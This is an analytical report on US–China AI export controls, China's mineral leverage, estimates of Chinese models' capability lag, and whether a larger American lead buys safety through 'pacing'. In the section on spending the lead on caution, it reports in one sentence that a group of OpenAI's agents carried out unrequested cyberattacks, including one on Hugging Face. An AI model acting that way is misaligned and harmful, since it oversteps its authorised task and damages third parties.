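In June and early July 2026, China's commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI to discuss limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, including open-weight ones. According to *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), officials also talked about restricting who can fund AI start-ups and treating leaks of AI technology as a national-security offence. People familiar with the talks said officials were worried that Washington might use Claude Mythos to attack Chinese software.

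Beijing had already taken steps to keep AI companies and researchers at home. In April, it ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, a Chinese-founded start-up that had moved abroad. It also investigated whether Manus and similar companies had broken export law, and in June it tightened its control of overseas deals involving Chinese technology.

On 16 October the ministry published draft controls on exports of 23 AI technologies, including some related to models, agents and computing clusters. The draft is milder than the ideas from July. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a company would need permission to deploy a restricted model on servers abroad, but foreigners could still use the model through a website, app or API. Technology that is already public would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simpler licensing.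 The ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable.

The draft therefore distinguishes between sending a model abroad and answering questions from abroad, roughly as American lawyers wanted Washington to do in June 2026. Models already published would stay available, but even a simple licence for new ones would let officials delay or refuse a release. Doing so often would weaken the open-weight strategy that has won Chinese developers so many foreign users. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that, until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

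### Leverage through minerals

China's strongest means of retaliation is its control of minerals. It refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, which manufacturers need for the magnets in cars, missiles and factory machines. It also produces nearly all the world's gallium, a metal used in some specialised chips. On 3 December 2024, a day after BIS announced controls on high-bandwidth memory, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States.

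In April 2025, China responded to new American tariffs by requiring licences for seven rare earths and magnets that contain them. Some foreign car factories ran short of parts within weeks. Patel and colleagues report that Commerce Secretary Lutnick later said the United States had to resume sales of Nvidia chips to China to restart the rare earth shipments. Lutnick had a motive to say this, since he was defending an unpopular decision, but the two governments did settle both issues at about the same time.

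The affiliates rule is better evidence of China's leverage. Ten days after BIS issued the rule in September 2025, China announced rare-earth controls that would cover products made in other countries, much as the American foreign direct product rule does. Under these controls, China would review exports for making advanced chips case by case. Both countries suspended their new rules in November. To protect its supply of minerals, the United States therefore gave up a way to close a known gap in its export controls.

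A year later, China reacted more cautiously to the American rule on rented chips. The commerce ministry said on 17 November 2026 that it firmly opposed the rule, according to Tao, but no major retaliation appears to have followed by early December.

Mineral controls encourage customers to find other suppliers, which is the same drawback Huang sees in chip controls. In July 2025, the Pentagon agreed to invest $400 million in MP Materials, which runs the only large American rare-earth mine, and guaranteed the company a minimum price for ten years. New mines and refineries take years to build, so China will probably keep most of this leverage until near the end of the decade.

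## How far behind Chinese models are

In 2026, most estimates put the best Chinese models three to ten months behind the best American models on the market. The range is wide mainly because the estimates use different tests. Even an exact figure would not show how much of the lag comes from American controls.

### Turning scores into months

Analysts usually measure the lag as the time since an American model first reached the level of today's best Chinese model. They can also forecast how long Chinese developers will need to match today's best American model. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, applied both measures to Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI announced on 16 July 2026. K3 was about five months behind by the usual measure. For the forecast, the trend in Chinese models suggested that none would match Claude Mythos Preview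 until March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic gave that model to selected partners.

Both calculations need a common scale, because different models are tested on different benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into a single scale. It estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the capability of each model together, much as examiners do when students take different exams.

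Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, shows how much judgement goes into the last step. Epoch AI gave it a score of 151.6, between GPT-5's 150.0 in August 2025 and Gemini 3 Pro's 153.5 that November. The lag is eight months if measured from GPT-5, which it narrowly beat, and five months if measured from Gemini 3 Pro, which beat it. Drawing a straight line between the two American models gives a lag of about seven months. The uncertainty in the score itself is even larger. Kimi K2.6's true score could be as low as 148.4 or as high as 159.3, which is above the 158.2 that GPT-5.5 scored when it came out three days later.

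### What the tests found

Since 2023, every model at the top of Epoch AI's index has come from the United States. In data through December 2025, Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), uses a similar method. It assumes that a model of capability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability:

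p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

In May 2026, CAISI (2026) published results for DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. On its scale, every 200 points triple the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds on any given task are higher by a factor of:

3^(460 / 200) ≈ 12.5

If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it 93% of the time. CAISI judged V4 Pro about as capable as GPT-5, which was then eight months old. Epoch AI, using partly different tests, also put V4 Pro almost level with GPT-5, at 149.7.

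Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has measured the lag in hacking skills alone. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that V4 Pro and Z.AI's GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) writes in *Import AI 465* that on 70 narrow tests GLM-5.2 came closest to Claude Opus 4.6, which is 4.3 months older. The lag was a bit longer in multi-step attacks on a simulated network.

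*How far behind are open models?* measures the time between a closed model first passing a given score on a benchmark and an open-weight model doing the same. It does this separately for each of 17 benchmarks, so it needs no common scale. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several scores in September 2024 that DeepSeek's R1 passed in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months.

The newest figures suggest the gap widened in autumn 2026, at least in points. On 27 October, the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) launched a new version of its Intelligence Index. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points, while Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had 46. By 8 December, according to Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 was 18 points ahead of the best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, which had 47. Huxiu compares this with a 4-point gap in January, but Artificial Analysis was using different tests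 then, so the growth from 12 points to 18 is a fairer comparison.

A gap in points can widen while the lag in months stays the same if American models are improving faster. The leading American score rose by 7 points in those six weeks. At that rate, 18 points is only about 15 weeks of progress, though one burst of releases is too little data for a reliable rate. On Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which tracks capability on one continuous scale, Kimi K3.1 Pro reached the level of an American model within 93 days, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). In late November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag may reach nine months.

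| Source | Date | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023 to 2025 | Chinese and American models | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI | From January 2026 | Open-weight and closed models | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | About 8 months |
| UK AISI | 2026 | Two Chinese models and closed models, hacking only | 4 to 7 months |
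| *How far behind are open models?* | 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, private tests | 8 to 10 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| scaling01 | July 2026 | Kimi K3 and American models | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| EconoTimes | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and an American model | 93 days |

### Why the figures disagree

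Estimates of the gap differ most between public and private tests. When anyone can download a test, its questions can end up in a model's training data, and developers can train the model on similar tasks until its score rises. By DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro was level with American models that were two months old. CAISI also found that V4 Pro scored within a few points of Claude Opus 4.6, or beat it, on public science and mathematics questions. But on PortBench, a private programming test that CAISI built, V4 Pro scored 44%, Opus 4.6 60% and GPT-5.5 78%.

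The Artificial Analysis index shows the same pattern. The best open-weight model trailed the leader by 3 points on the old version and by 12 on the new one, which gives 60% of its weight to tests with private questions or answers. Some of that increase may come from harder tasks, since Artificial Analysis changed several tests at once. Kimi K3.1 Pro still had the highest score of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line work, but it scored 34% on a new set of scientific tasks, compared with 63% for GPT-6 Astra.

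Private tests are probably closer to the truth, but they can exaggerate the lag. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run a Chinese developer's open-weight model through another company instead of sending the questions to the developer. *How far behind are open models?* warns that a faulty installation there can lower the model's score without anyone noticing. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems in one of the private mathematics tests, which could inflate American scores.

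User votes make the gap look smallest. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) concluded that the distance between the top American and Chinese models had "closed almost completely", with a gap of 2.7% on a leaderboard where people compare two anonymous answers and pick the better one. The percentage itself means little, because the zero point of such a scale is arbitrary. Top scores were around 1,500, so 2.7% is about 40 points, and the American model's expected share of the votes is:

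1 / (1 + 10^(−40/400)) ≈ 56%

Adding 1,000 to every leaderboard score would shrink the percentage gap to 1.6% without changing any votes. A 56% share is still a narrow lead, but people vote for answers they like, and many everyday questions are too easy to show which of two strong models is better. In July, users preferred Kimi K3 to Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol for building web pages, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). K3 was much further behind on difficult mathematics, trailing the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro.

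State media also prefer to give the gap as a percentage. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported in October that it had shrunk to around 3%, the lowest on record. Stanford's figure was already slightly lower, so the newspaper was probably using a different measure.

Many estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones, not Chinese models with American ones. In *How far behind are open models?*, counting only Chinese open-weight models makes the lag notably longer before July 2024, when Meta's Llama models were among the best open-weight models, but barely changes it after that. Alibaba also keeps some of its best models closed, including Qwen3.7-Max, and in October Moonshot had not yet published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The best downloadable model then scored 32 on the Artificial Analysis index, 26 points behind the leader, while the best Chinese model was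 12 points behind.

Epoch AI's average lag of four months since January is for open-weight models. Kimi K2.5, the leading open-weight model in January, was 5.7 months behind if we count back to the first American model that beat it, as we did above for Kimi K2.6. The average therefore probably depends on how Epoch AI treats models with similar scores. Mozilla, which promotes open-source software, also arrived at four months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

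Nearly all these figures measure the lag from the day an American developer releases a model, so they understate China's lag by however long the developer held the model back. Anthropic's employees could use Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, but the public got nothing comparable until Fable 5 came out on 9 June. Measuring from February instead of June adds three and a half months to the lag for any Chinese model that reaches this level. Chinese developers may hold models back too, but scaling01 thinks American developers spend longer on safety testing, which could add about a month to the true lag.

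### Criticisms of the government tests

CAISI and BIS are both part of the Commerce Department. The department has an interest in finding that China is behind, but not so far behind that the controls seem unnecessary. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick publicly cited the Kimi K3 results as a sign of American leadership. CAISI's report on an earlier Moonshot model also measured how often the model repeated Communist Party talking points and noted that few people had downloaded it, so these reports cover more than capability.

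Outsiders can't check PortBench, because CAISI has not published it. V4 Pro's score on the hacking benchmark is partly an estimate, because CAISI ran only some of the tasks and estimated its results on the rest. These two tests and the abstract-reasoning test account for most of V4 Pro's deficit. A different mix of subjects, such as one that gave mathematics more weight, would have produced a shorter estimated lag.

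CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, ran V4 Pro on chips it rented with the settings DeepSeek recommended, and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that the model was working. The best reason to believe CAISI's figure is that Epoch AI, which has no role in the export controls, reached almost the same result for V4 Pro.

More seriously, people quote the eight months as China's lag, but it is only V4 Pro's. Kimi K2.6 came out four days earlier and scored about two points higher on Epoch AI's scale. The error ranges are wide enough that Kimi K2.6 may not be better, but if it is, China's lag that week was closer to five to seven months.

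The evidence on Kimi K3 is more limited. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only hacking. Its overall score comes from 41 tasks, all involving flaws in the same part of Google's Chrome browser. K3 never took full control of the target program, while the best American models did so on an average of 20 tasks. In a simulated attack on a company's network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. Chris McGuire of CFR interprets the assessment as showing a lag of about six months in hacking.

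The testers switched off the American models' safeguards, which makes sense for comparing capability. But ordinary customers get those models with safeguards on, while K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks. K3 might therefore have been more useful to a criminal than a stronger American model that refuses to help.

K3 may also be weaker at hacking than at other subjects. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the result. This is plausible because American models refuse most hacking requests, which leaves a distiller little to copy. If so, K3 is less far behind in other subjects than in hacking.

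### The delays at Z.AI and Moonshot

The closest thing to direct evidence that American measures slow Chinese developers is a Reuters report from 26 November 2026. Two people familiar with the matter said Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, that month but had not. According to The Business Times, one of them attributed the delay partly to increasingly effective defences against distillation. The same person said that Z.AI had hoped to release the model by the end of the year, but that the new limits on rented chips could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

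Moonshot usually takes six months between major releases. It expects to take 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas compute, which would delay Kimi K4 until around mid-2027. According to *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026), the company has tried to adapt by starting to distill Google's and Meta's models when OpenAI's and Anthropic's became harder to copy, and by stepping up its efforts to rent chips in Europe. It also plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites a report by The Information that Nvidia chips abroad were crucial to developing Kimi K3, and notes that all these claims come from insiders.

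The sources are anonymous, and some of the claims rest on one person. Z.AI never publicly promised GLM-5.5 for November, so outsiders can't confirm that it is late. The companies also have reasons to slant their accounts. Z.AI has shareholders in Hong Kong, and American restrictions are a less embarrassing explanation for a delay than a failed training run. Both companies might want Beijing to let in more Nvidia chips, or Washington to believe that its restrictions are already tight enough.

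An insider who blames the distillation defences, however, is admitting that the company was relying on distillation. China's government calls accusations of distillation groundless, so an insider would have little reason to make this up. That makes the claim about GLM-5.5 more credible than a general complaint about chips would be.

BIS's rule on rented chips took effect on 19 November, too late to explain much of the delay to GLM-5.5, which was due that month. American developers had been strengthening their distillation defences through the autumn, which fits the timing better. But GLM-5.5 has about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as the model behind GLM-5.4, and such a large increase often causes delays by itself.

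The forecast of 12 months between Moonshot's releases is for a complete cut-off, which may never happen. If it does, and each new Kimi model is still as close to the American frontier on release day as before, Moonshot's average lag would grow by three months. This is because waiting for the next model adds an average of three months to the lag when releases are six months apart, and six months when they are 12 months apart. The increase is at the low end of the three to five months that the formula from earlier in the report gives for strict enforcement. China's overall lag would grow by less, because other Chinese developers would release models in between.

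### Are the controls responsible for the lag?

A steady lag of around seven months is consistent with three explanations. The controls may be stopping China from catching up. They may have no effect, because Chinese developers trail for other reasons and following is easier than leading. Or they may deprive Chinese developers of a lot of compute, but the developers make up for it through smuggling, renting and distillation.

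McGuire favours the last explanation. He says China is using every available route to keep the lag to six to eight months, and is becoming more reliant on American technology as a result. This may well be right, but it is hard to disprove, because a growing lag can be read as the controls working, and a steady or shrinking one as Chinese developers finding more ways around them. Testing the idea requires measuring the workarounds separately and seeing whether the lag grows when they become harder to use.

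The record around each rule does not settle the question:

- **October 2022.** Epoch AI's comparison starts in 2023, so it has no "before" period. The rule also left the fast H800 on sale in China.
- **October 2023.** BIS banned the H800, and the lag then shrank. *How far behind are open models?* finds the smallest gap around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1.
- **July 2024.** OpenAI blocked API traffic from China, six months before that low point.
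- **2025.** The gap grew again. BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory in December 2024 and stopped H20 sales for several months in 2025.
- **September 2025.** Anthropic barred Chinese-owned companies. By mid-2026, the lag in hacking had fallen from between six and ten months to between four and seven.
- **Autumn 2026.** American developers strengthened their distillation defences, and BIS restricted rented chips. The gap on the Artificial Analysis index grew by half in six weeks.

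Chip rules probably act slowly, which would explain why they appear from this list to help China about as often as they hurt it. DeepSeek trained V3, the basis for R1, on H800s more than a year after BIS banned their sale. The gap grew in 2025, which could be a delayed effect of the 2023 rule, but could equally be a result of the enormous sums American companies were spending on data centres by then. The widening in autumn 2026 is even weaker evidence that chip rules hurt China, because the rule on rented chips was less than three weeks old and most of the widening came from new American models. The leading American score rose by 7 points and the leading Chinese score by 1.

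The export controls do not target France, so the French company Mistral could buy as many Nvidia chips as it could afford. Its Medium 3 model, released in May 2025, still scored lower on Epoch AI's scale (134.9) than DeepSeek's R1 (139.3), which was released four months earlier. Access to chips alone is not enough to keep up with the frontier. But Mistral has far less money than Alibaba and a smaller pool of researchers to hire from than China's developers, so the comparison can't show how well Chinese developers would do with the same access to chips.

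Comparing Chinese models' performance across subjects could help identify the effect of copying. If distillation keeps them close to American models, they should do best where American answers are easy to collect, such as programming, and worst where American models refuse to answer. Kimi K3 fits this pattern, since it has a top ranking for web pages and lags far behind in hacking. But its results would look similar if Moonshot had put most of its effort into the skills its customers pay for.

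The best opportunity to distinguish the effect of losing rented chips from that of the distillation defences comes in 2027, because Chinese developers depend on foreign data centres to different degrees. Moonshot trains its models on chips it rents abroad, while Z.AI has partly switched on its own data centre with Chinese chips. The distillation defences affect both companies. BIS may refuse most data centres a licence to keep serving Chinese customers after the February deadline. If it does, and Moonshot's releases slow down much more than Z.AI's, the loss of rented chips would be the most likely reason. If both slow down equally, the distillation defences would be a better explanation. If neither slows down, the controls probably matter less than their supporters think, unless Moonshot has found enough chips in Europe.

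## Whether a larger American lead makes AI safer

If strict enforcement of the controls sets Chinese developers back by the three to five months estimated earlier, whether that makes AI safer depends on what American developers do with the extra time and how China reacts. Supporters of the controls hope that a short lead could become a lasting one once AI does much of the AI research. They also argue that American developers can slow down for safety only if China slows down too. Critics reply that the controls make China race harder and make agreements on AI risk less likely.

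### How a short lead could become a lasting one

Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025) that if China could not get millions of chips, only the United States and its allies would have the most powerful models, at least for a while. He thought this lead might last, because AI systems can help build better ones.

The argument assumes that AI will greatly speed up AI research, which looks more likely now than it did then. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it is increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. Rhodium Group thinks models that build their successors without human help are not yet possible but may be close.

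Faster research does not by itself make a lead permanent. Suppose a Chinese developer is six months behind an American one, and research doubles in speed once models reach a certain level. By the time the Chinese developer reaches that level, the American developer has made progress that would have taken a year at the old speed, so the gap in capability has doubled. But Chinese research now doubles in speed too and covers the same progress in six months, so the Chinese developer is still six months behind.

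The lag would grow only if Chinese research stayed slower even with equally good models. A chip shortage could keep it slower. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that a leading American developer has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. The American developer would then gain almost 11 months of Chinese-speed progress every year. The lag has not grown nearly that fast, probably because many American methods reach China. Parrack calls the lead "functionally illusory" if China can take most of it overnight by distilling models, stealing weights or copying secrets.

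A lead in AI would also have to give the United States power over other countries. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) objects that Amodei asserts this more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks which capabilities matter, how large the lead would have to be, and why manufacturing, energy and minerals would stop mattering. The United States was ahead in AI in 2025 but still suspended the affiliates rule to protect its supply of rare earths, which supports his point. A much more capable AI might change that, but Bauschard asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control it.

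Even a permanent lead would mainly reduce the risk that an authoritarian government gets powerful AI first. It would do little to reduce the risk that developers lose control of an American model, unless they used the lead to be more careful.

### Spending the lead on caution

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei argued that denying chips to autocracies would give democracies a buffer that they could use to build AI more carefully. He went further in September, proposing "pacing" after a group of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, including one on the AI company Hugging Face. Pacing means giving developers enough time to make each model safe and outside evaluators enough time to confirm it, without halting training. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

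In the same essay, Amodei called for tighter limits on China's access to chips, including a crackdown on smuggling and remote access, according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026).

If Chinese developers keep up their current speed, American developers can delay a given capability by at most the length of their lead before China reaches it first. With a lead of seven months, strict enforcement of the controls would raise that limit to between 10 and 12 months. Even a delay that long would barely reach the bottom of Amodei's range, and it would use up the whole lead.

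Some caution might not slow developers down. Parrack points out that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already set OpenAI back by weeks to months, so a steadier pace might avoid some delays. He also thinks the American advantage in compute, which he puts at 9 to 1, matters more than a few months' lead in research. By his figures, an American developer could match its Chinese counterpart's research speed with about 29% of its own compute and use the rest for safety, security and customers. This depends on the export controls remaining effective, and on China not pooling its chips in one project while American developers stay separate.

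People disagree about how much room the United States has to pace AI development. Vagle (2026), in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, thinks people who fear that pacing would let China win misread Beijing's capabilities. (In the late 1950s, many Americans feared a "missile gap", a Soviet lead in long-range missiles that turned out not to exist.) Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University calls the gap between American and Chinese models "narrow and fragile" (ABC News, *As the world debates the risks of AI*, 2026).

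### Why the current lag may be the wrong measure

The calculation above assumes that Chinese developers would keep the same pace if American developers slowed down. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) challenges this assumption. It divides Chinese capability into a homegrown part, which comes from domestic chips, researchers and data, and a part obtained from the United States through routes such as distillation, espionage and smuggled chips. If new American models arrive more slowly, Chinese developers have less to copy. The gap that matters for pacing is therefore the one that would exist if American developers slowed down.

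Suppose half of Chinese progress depends on new American models, and American developers cut their speed by half. Chinese developers then fall to 75% of their old speed. They catch up by a quarter of a month's progress each month, so a seven-month lead lasts 28 months. American developers make 14 months' worth of progress in that time, which is a delay of 14 months instead of seven. In general, if the lead is L and a share d of Chinese progress depends on new American models:

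longest delay = L / (1 − d)

The table applies this to a lead of seven months and to one of 11 months, roughly what strict enforcement might produce.

| Share of Chinese progress that depends on new American models | Longest delay with a 7-month lead | Longest delay with an 11-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 months | 11 months |
| A quarter | 9 months | 15 months |
| Half | 14 months | 22 months |
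| Three quarters | 28 months | 44 months |

On this reasoning, if distillation is the main reason the gap is narrow, the United States can slow down without losing much of its lead. Blocking distillation would be better still, because Chinese developers would lose that help whether or not American developers slowed down. tilmanr and Schaeffer single out distillation because it may contribute a lot to the narrow gap and is relatively easy to fix.

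The argument is sound, but nobody has measured d. It is smaller than the total American contribution to Chinese progress, because smuggled chips work just as well when American developers slow down. Chinese developers could also keep learning from existing American models for some time before they ran out of useful things to copy.

### When a larger lead buys caution

A lead makes caution possible, but developers still have to choose it. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman of Oxford University, presents a simple model of this choice. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI avoids disaster with probability s.

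A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely. The "enmity" e is 0 if the team doesn't mind losing and 1 if it thinks losing is as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capability, with the leader ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake only by choosing safety below s − Δ, so overtaking is worth at most s − Δ to it. Staying behind is worth s(1 − e). The follower stays behind as long as s(1 − e) is at least s − Δ, so the most safety the leader can afford is:

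s = Δ / e, up to a maximum of 1

If Δ is 0.2 and e is 0.5, the leader can take enough precautions for a 40% chance of avoiding disaster. Controls that double the lead raise this to 80%. But if they also double China's enmity, meaning how bad it thinks an American victory would be, e rises to 1 and the chance falls back to 40%. Controls help if they increase the lead by a larger factor than they increase China's enmity.

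The leader also has American rivals. Suppose one of them is only 0.05 behind, with an enmity of 0.1, so that the leader would be overtaken at home if it raised safety above 50%. Doubling the lead over China then raises safety from 40% to only 50%, rather than to 80%. After that, slowing China further has no effect on safety unless American developers agree to slow down.

Such an agreement is difficult. Leicht and Singer (2026) write in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that developers would need a common standard, a way to check compliance and government support. When they wrote in September, President Trump had indicated he was not interested, and some people thought he could use antitrust law to stop companies from coordinating. The public is more sympathetic. In an October poll cited in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026), 64% of Americans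 said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a White House accord has since advocated steps similar to Anthropic's decision to let outside evaluators work inside the company.

There is also some evidence that a leading developer will voluntarily give up time. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei revealed in November that Anthropic had delayed training. But *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for everyone to slow down. A coordinated slowdown would help Anthropic keep its position.

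The model overstates how much a larger lead improves safety, for two reasons. It assumes that developers gain nothing by finishing earlier, so the leader always uses its whole lead for safety. Real developers earn more by releasing sooner, and might use a larger lead to grow faster. The model also counts only the winner's safety, although a less capable AI system with weak safeguards can still help criminals attack computer networks.

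### Whether the controls feed a race

Stan reports that China's commerce ministry called Amodei's September essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI", although Amodei does not speak for the US government. The foreign ministry dismissed the essay as "fearmongering".

Three Chinese researchers told the state-run Global Times that Amodei wanted both to cooperate with China and to contain it. Xiang Ligang, a telecoms analyst, said Amodei accepts that pacing would eventually require China's cooperation but openly wants to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. The newspaper chose these researchers, so they may not represent Chinese experts in general, but the tension they describe is real, because China has little reason to slow down under an arrangement designed to keep it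 behind.

Beijing has its own reasons to worry about AI, though. Chen Yixin, the state security minister, warned in September that AI could threaten China's political security and make cyberattacks easier, and named Claude and GPT as examples. Leicht and Singer think China's rejection of pacing reflects geopolitics and could change as Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. If so, the controls might delay that change, because Chinese developers would take longer to build models that show those signs.

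When Chinese leaders discuss what would build trust, they mostly talk about shared rules and access to technology. Chip controls are close to the opposite of what Premier Li Qiang asked for in July 2025, when he proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation and warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies.

The controls have strained talks between the United States and China but have not prevented narrow agreements. At the two governments' first formal talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, the Chinese side complained about American restrictions. Six months later, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Nobody can say whether the two governments would have agreed on more without the controls, since they also disagree about Taiwan, trade and much else.

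Critics also fear that the controls push Chinese developers to skimp on safety. A company that is short of chips and trying to catch up may well save time and compute by running fewer safety tests. The weak safeguards on Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 are consistent with this, but the company also faces strong competition within China, which would pressure it to release quickly anyway. There is no good evidence that Chinese developers would test more if they had more chips.

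### Controls as a bargaining chip

The United States has already traded export controls for minerals and better trade relations, but not for AI safety. Trump and Xi agreed to the truce over the affiliates rule and rare earths when they met in South Korea in October 2025. It also included lower American tariffs and Chinese purchases of soybeans. Trump said they had not discussed Nvidia's Blackwell chips. When he allowed H200 sales that December, he wrote that Xi had responded positively, but he announced no Chinese concession in return.

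None of the deals reported from Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026 exchanged access to chips for a commitment on AI safety. Trump wanted Xi to use China's influence with Iran, and Xi wanted a halt to American arms sales to Taiwan, according to WPLG's *Trump hails ‘truly great friendship’ with China’s Xi Jinping as summit begins* (2026). Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported that the two governments agreed to set up a dialogue on AI risks and benefits, with the next round due in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House also announced Chinese purchases of American coal and better tariff treatment for $30 billion of goods in each direction, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026).

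The incident channel could be useful if, for example, a group of AI agents accidentally attacked Chinese computers and Beijing had to decide whether the attack was deliberate. It was also easy to agree on, because neither side had to slow down or give anything up. Two months later, BIS issued its rule on rented chips, days before Trump left to meet Xi in Shenzhen. Rhodium Group calls the rule the bureau's biggest move on technology controls in Trump's second term.

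In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026) argue that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States should use the threat of throttling China to get a deal that binds both countries.

Such a threat works only if Beijing believes that Washington would ease the pressure in return for cooperation. This conflicts with Amodei's plan, in which the United States seeks safety coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls". The United States may slow China with controls it will never lift, but it cannot trade them for an agreement. The repeated reversals over the H20 have also made American promises less credible, and Beijing's refusal to let in most H200s suggests that it may not concede much for permission to buy chips.

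Rented compute might be a better offer. China's developers clearly want it, and American cloud companies could cut them off if China's government broke the deal. Chipmaking equipment would be more valuable to China, but the United States could not take it back.

Each country would also need to check that the other was complying. Leicht and Singer say the science of verification is at an early stage. One approach is to count each country's large clusters of chips and monitor how their owners use them. The controls probably make this harder, because smugglers hide chips from both governments, and Chinese-made chips would not contain any tracking features that American law might require.

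### Costs in other countries

Some of this lead comes at the expense of people outside the United States and China. Malaysian data-centre operators and Dutch and Japanese equipment makers lose business, and programmers in Hong Kong cannot officially use Claude.

If the extra time helps prevent a disaster, these people benefit too. But they have no say in whether American developers use that time to improve safety, and the United States needs their governments' help to enforce the controls. Malaysia may be less willing to turn away Chinese customers if American cloud companies take over the business and use the chips to develop AI faster.
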